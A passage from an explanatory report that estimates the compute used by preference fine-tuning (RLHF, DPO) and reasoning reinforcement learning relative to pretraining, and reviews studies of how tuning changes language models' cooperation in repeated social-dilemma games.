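A total in FLOP is also a poor measure of how much natural selection took place. Today's 7 billion people, at the same 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would match the hominin total in 30 to 300 years, or about a dozen generations at most. The hominins had something like 80,000 generations in which selection could act, and a larger population thinking for a shorter time would not have had the same effect.

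## The compute cost of preference fine-tuning

A pretrained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then train it on judgments about which of two responses is better (preference fine-tuning). In developers' published budgets, the second step uses from less than 0.1% to about 2% as much compute as pretraining. Recent tests suggest that preference fine-tuning doesn't reliably make models more cooperative.

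### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network to predict their judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate good responses that labelers wrote, using about 13,000 prompts.
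2. Labelers rank several responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
3. The model writes responses to 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO, the algorithm that also trained the hide-and-seek agents, then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The difference between the reward model's scores for two responses gives the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. Nine responses make 36 pairs but take only nine forward passes, because the reward model scores each response once.

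In the third step, the model also loses reward for drifting away from the supervised version, much as AlphaStar did for drifting away from human play. This is because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text very different from the kinds it was trained to score. To measure the drift, a frozen copy of the supervised model has to process every response too.

The third step therefore involves up to four networks. If the program learns from each response once, the compute per token is roughly as follows:

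| Task | Network | FLOP per parameter (worked out) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the response | Model in training | 2 |
| Measuring drift | Frozen copy | 2 |
| Scoring the response | Reward model | 2 |
| Learning from the score | Model in training | 6 |
| Learning to predict the score | Critic | 6 |

If all four networks are the same size, the total is 18 FLOP per parameter per token. InstructGPT's largest model had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had only 6 billion, and its critic started as a copy of the reward model. By this count, these two small networks added about 3% to the compute used by the other two, while full-sized ones would have added 80%. OpenAI found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

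### What InstructGPT used

OpenAI reported these totals for the 175-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days (reported) | FLOP (converted) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

The 60 petaflop/s-days include some compute for training on pretraining text, not just for preference learning. The figure is for a version that kept learning from this text during reinforcement learning to stop its scores on public language tests from falling.

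*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives outside estimates for some of the same stages. It estimates that supervised fine-tuning used 426 million tokens, or 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Its estimate for the reward model is 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This assumes one response per prompt, though labelers ranked four to nine, but nine times as much compute would still be less than half a percent of the compute for reinforcement learning. The paper's estimate for RLHF is 0.2% of pretraining, an eighth of the share that follows from OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI's numbers are more reliable because OpenAI ran the training.

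Labelers preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. According to estimates in the 2023 paper, supervised fine-tuning improved these ratings more than a 30-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, and RLHF then improved them by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. But the tuned models did little or no better than the originals on standard language tests.

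### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from preferences without a separate reward model and without writing new responses during training. The method, DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF: a high reward with little drift from the frozen copy. A setting called β controls how heavily drift counts. In the ideal solution, the model's probability for each response is proportional to

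**frozen copy's probability × e^(reward ÷ β)**

Solving this for the reward gives

**reward = β × log(model's probability ÷ frozen copy's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt**

The last term involves a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute. But the chance that a labeler prefers one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term is the same for both and cancels. The remaining terms depend on probabilities that the model and its frozen copy can calculate directly.

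Training then repeats a short loop:

1. The program takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response.
2. The model and the frozen copy each calculate the probability of both responses.
3. The formula turns these probabilities into two rewards, and their difference into a predicted chance that the labeler chose the preferred response.
4. The update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger when the prediction was wrong.

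If β is 0.1, then for the model to predict the labeler's choice with 90% confidence, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one must be about 3.5 billion times as high as in the frozen copy. If each response has 500 tokens, the model can reach this by making every preferred token only 2.2% more likely and every rejected token 2.2% less likely.

Training the model takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running the frozen copy takes 2, for a total of 8. Storing the frozen copy's outputs on the first pass over the data avoids recomputing them on later passes.

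### A worked example

Take 300,000 pairs of 500-token responses and a model with 8 billion parameters. The totals here are arithmetic, not reported budgets, and they ignore the length of the prompts:

- **DPO:** 300,000 × 2 × 500 tokens × 8 × 10⁹ parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- **RLHF:** 300,000 responses of 500 tokens, with four full-sized networks at 18 FLOP per parameter, also take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training the reward model is extra.
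- **Pretraining:** 15 trillion tokens × 8 × 10⁹ parameters × 6 FLOP ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Pretraining therefore takes nearly 40,000 times as much compute as DPO. The two tuning methods need similar amounts of arithmetic but can take very different amounts of machine time. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented set of tuned models, gives about 28 hours on two eight-GPU machines for PPO (448 GPU-hours) and about 4 hours on one machine for DPO (32 GPU-hours). In PPO, the model generates responses one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle, whereas DPO processes whole responses at once.

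DPO still needs responses to compare, so some of the sampling happens before training. For Tülu 3, up to four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The final sets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one, close to the number in the worked example. Adding pairs improved performance only if they came with new prompts. Expanding a set from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing the same prompts hardly changed average performance, although training on the larger set would take about six times as much compute.

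### Published budgets

The most detailed recent budget is for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the H100 GPU-hours for every stage. The 32-billion-parameter model has a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly.

| Stage | Think (GPU-hours) | Instruct (GPU-hours) |
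|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (shared) | 1,050,287 | 1,050,287 |
| Supervised tuning on reasoning (shared) | 18,070 | 18,070 |
| Supervised tuning on instructions | none | 647 |
| DPO | 661 | 775 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing responses | 68,500 | 2,853 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 27,400 | 2,853 |

The two DPO runs each took 0.06% to 0.07% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. At the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* (2025) assumes, each run would cost less than $1,600.

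Pretraining the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens took 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 28% of what the GPUs could have done at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At the same utilization, the two DPO runs would have taken about 7 × 10²⁰ and 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The real totals are probably lower, since the GPUs drew only about half as much power during DPO as during pretraining.

The four final DPO runs for the two model sizes took 1,947 GPU-hours, while experiments and discarded versions took another 65,322, or 97% of the total for preference tuning, compared with 68% for pretraining. The developers also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip to generate data for supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues don't say how much of this went into preference pairs, but even a small share would exceed what the final DPO runs used.

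*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of direct preference optimization (DPO), reports 9,326 H100 GPU-hours for experiments on five sizes of Qwen3 models, including 2,603 for evaluation. The total is twelve times the GPU-hours used in the DPO run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

GPU-hours also overstate how much arithmetic fine-tuning and alignment take relative to pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 A100 GPU-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for fine-tuning and alignment, 1.7% as many. In those 4,000 hours the GPUs performed 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 8% of what they could have done at their 16-bit peak. If pretraining ran at 30% of peak, fine-tuning and alignment took about 0.5% as much arithmetic as pretraining.

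Training a model to have a particular character can take even less compute. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt one of 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to joke about serious topics. A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and they used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them.

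If these 12,000 texts averaged 2,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model. This assumes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and, because training used LoRA adapters, 4 to train on it. The estimate excludes the DPO stage and the larger model's answers.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. No comparable breakdown of later training stages exists for models of that size, so those stages may not take as small a share of compute as they did for Olmo 3.

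### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The last two rows of the Olmo 3 table cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is separate from preference tuning and mainly aims to improve reasoning. A program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem, so the reward doesn't require judging which response people prefer. Including these rows would greatly overstate the compute used for preference tuning.

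For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, this stage took 95,900 GPU-hours, 145 times as many as DPO and 9% as many as pretraining. The model's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for the GPUs that generated those responses.

The stage looks much smaller when measured in FLOP. The updates covered about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and train on it, the total is 5 to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 0.5% of pretraining and about the same as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. By this count, the GPUs did less than 2% of the arithmetic they were capable of. The true figure is somewhat higher because the count leaves out discarded responses and the extra computation for attention over long texts.

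### Cooperation after tuning

Most of this training rewards a model for helping one user. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes models more cooperative when their interests conflict with those of others. They used seven families of open models, including Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. For each family, they compared the pretrained model, the version after supervised tuning, and the version after further training on preferences or rewards. In one family, this further training was for mathematics, so the last group isn't purely preference-tuned.

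Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, with 84 combinations of payoffs. The prompts told them that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the goal was to earn as many points as possible in the long run. The table gives the average rate of cooperation when the models could see the last 40 rounds, worked out from the paper's results for four payoff settings in each game:

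| Game | Pretrained | After supervised tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering so that everyone benefits | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The tuned models cooperated less in every game, but most of the drop occurred during supervised tuning. In the third game, supervised tuning lowered cooperation by 40 points, and preference or reward training then lowered it by only 4 more. The model families also differed widely, so these results are weak evidence that preference training itself reduces cooperation.

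The pretrained models may not have been deliberately cooperative either. In the third game, they paid 54% of the time whether the benefit to the others was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost. A model choosing at random would pay about as often. Part of the decline may therefore come from tuned models responding more to the payoffs.

When Liu and colleagues let the models see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points in those that had supervised tuning and 11 points in those trained further. They suggest that a model that stops cooperating after its partner defects gives the partner a reason to stop too. If neither is quick to start again, cooperation keeps falling.

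In the shared-pool game, models with preference or reward training contributed 9 percentage points more often than supervised ones when they made one decision with no history, but about 1 point less often over 200 rounds. A developer who tested only single decisions might wrongly conclude that the final training stage had made the models more cooperative.

Liu and colleagues gave models the same records of past rounds but told them either that the current round was the last or that another was very likely. When another round was very likely, the pretrained models held back from the shared resource 6 percentage points more often, and the models with preference or reward training did so 25 points more often. In most of the other games, the prospect of another round made little difference.

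Further training after RLHF can also raise cooperation. In one model family with seven training stages, cooperation increased after reinforcement learning on following instructions, but it still declined with longer memory.

Training for reasoning may have the opposite effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tests models in a public goods game where players can join an institution that lets them pay to enforce cooperation. It reports that models with stronger reasoning were less cooperative.

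### Habits and dispositions

Even when a tuned model cooperates, it may have learned a way of talking that disappears when the situation looks different. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which four tuned models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves.

When the models only named a move, the three larger ones, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round, even though the prompt identified mutual defection as the equilibrium. The steady cooperation disappeared when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, although the payoffs were the same. One of the three, Llama-3-70B, also defected almost constantly when the prompt asked it to reason step by step first.

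The models had apparently learned to respond to the word "Cooperate" more than to the situation. Preference tuning may not have taught them this, because all four models had already gone through instruction tuning and the main comparison included no pretrained-only versions.

Even with neutral labels, however, the models were not good selfish players. On 48 randomly generated games, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models lacked a consistent strategy than that they had a hidden selfish one.

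Maiya and colleagues offer a partial reply. When they prompted models to drop their characters, trained characters held up better than ones created by instructions or by directly altering the model's internal activity. They also had models choose between pairs of traits, and another model identified each choice from the response. The average correlation between different models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the same character. Training therefore changed more than a few learned phrases, since the change appeared in the models' choices even when nobody asked them to describe themselves.

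But these tests used ordinary conversations, where the model gives up nothing by answering kindly. They don't show whether a caring model would give up some of its own reward to benefit others in a repeated game, or keep cooperating after a partner defects. The same procedure also produced the malicious character, so a character that withstands hostile prompts need not be cooperative. A more direct test would have models trained for a caring character play *Coopshift*'s 200-round games with neutral labels. Models can also learn from the games themselves, as Piche and colleagues' models did, but that requires someone to choose the games and the reward.
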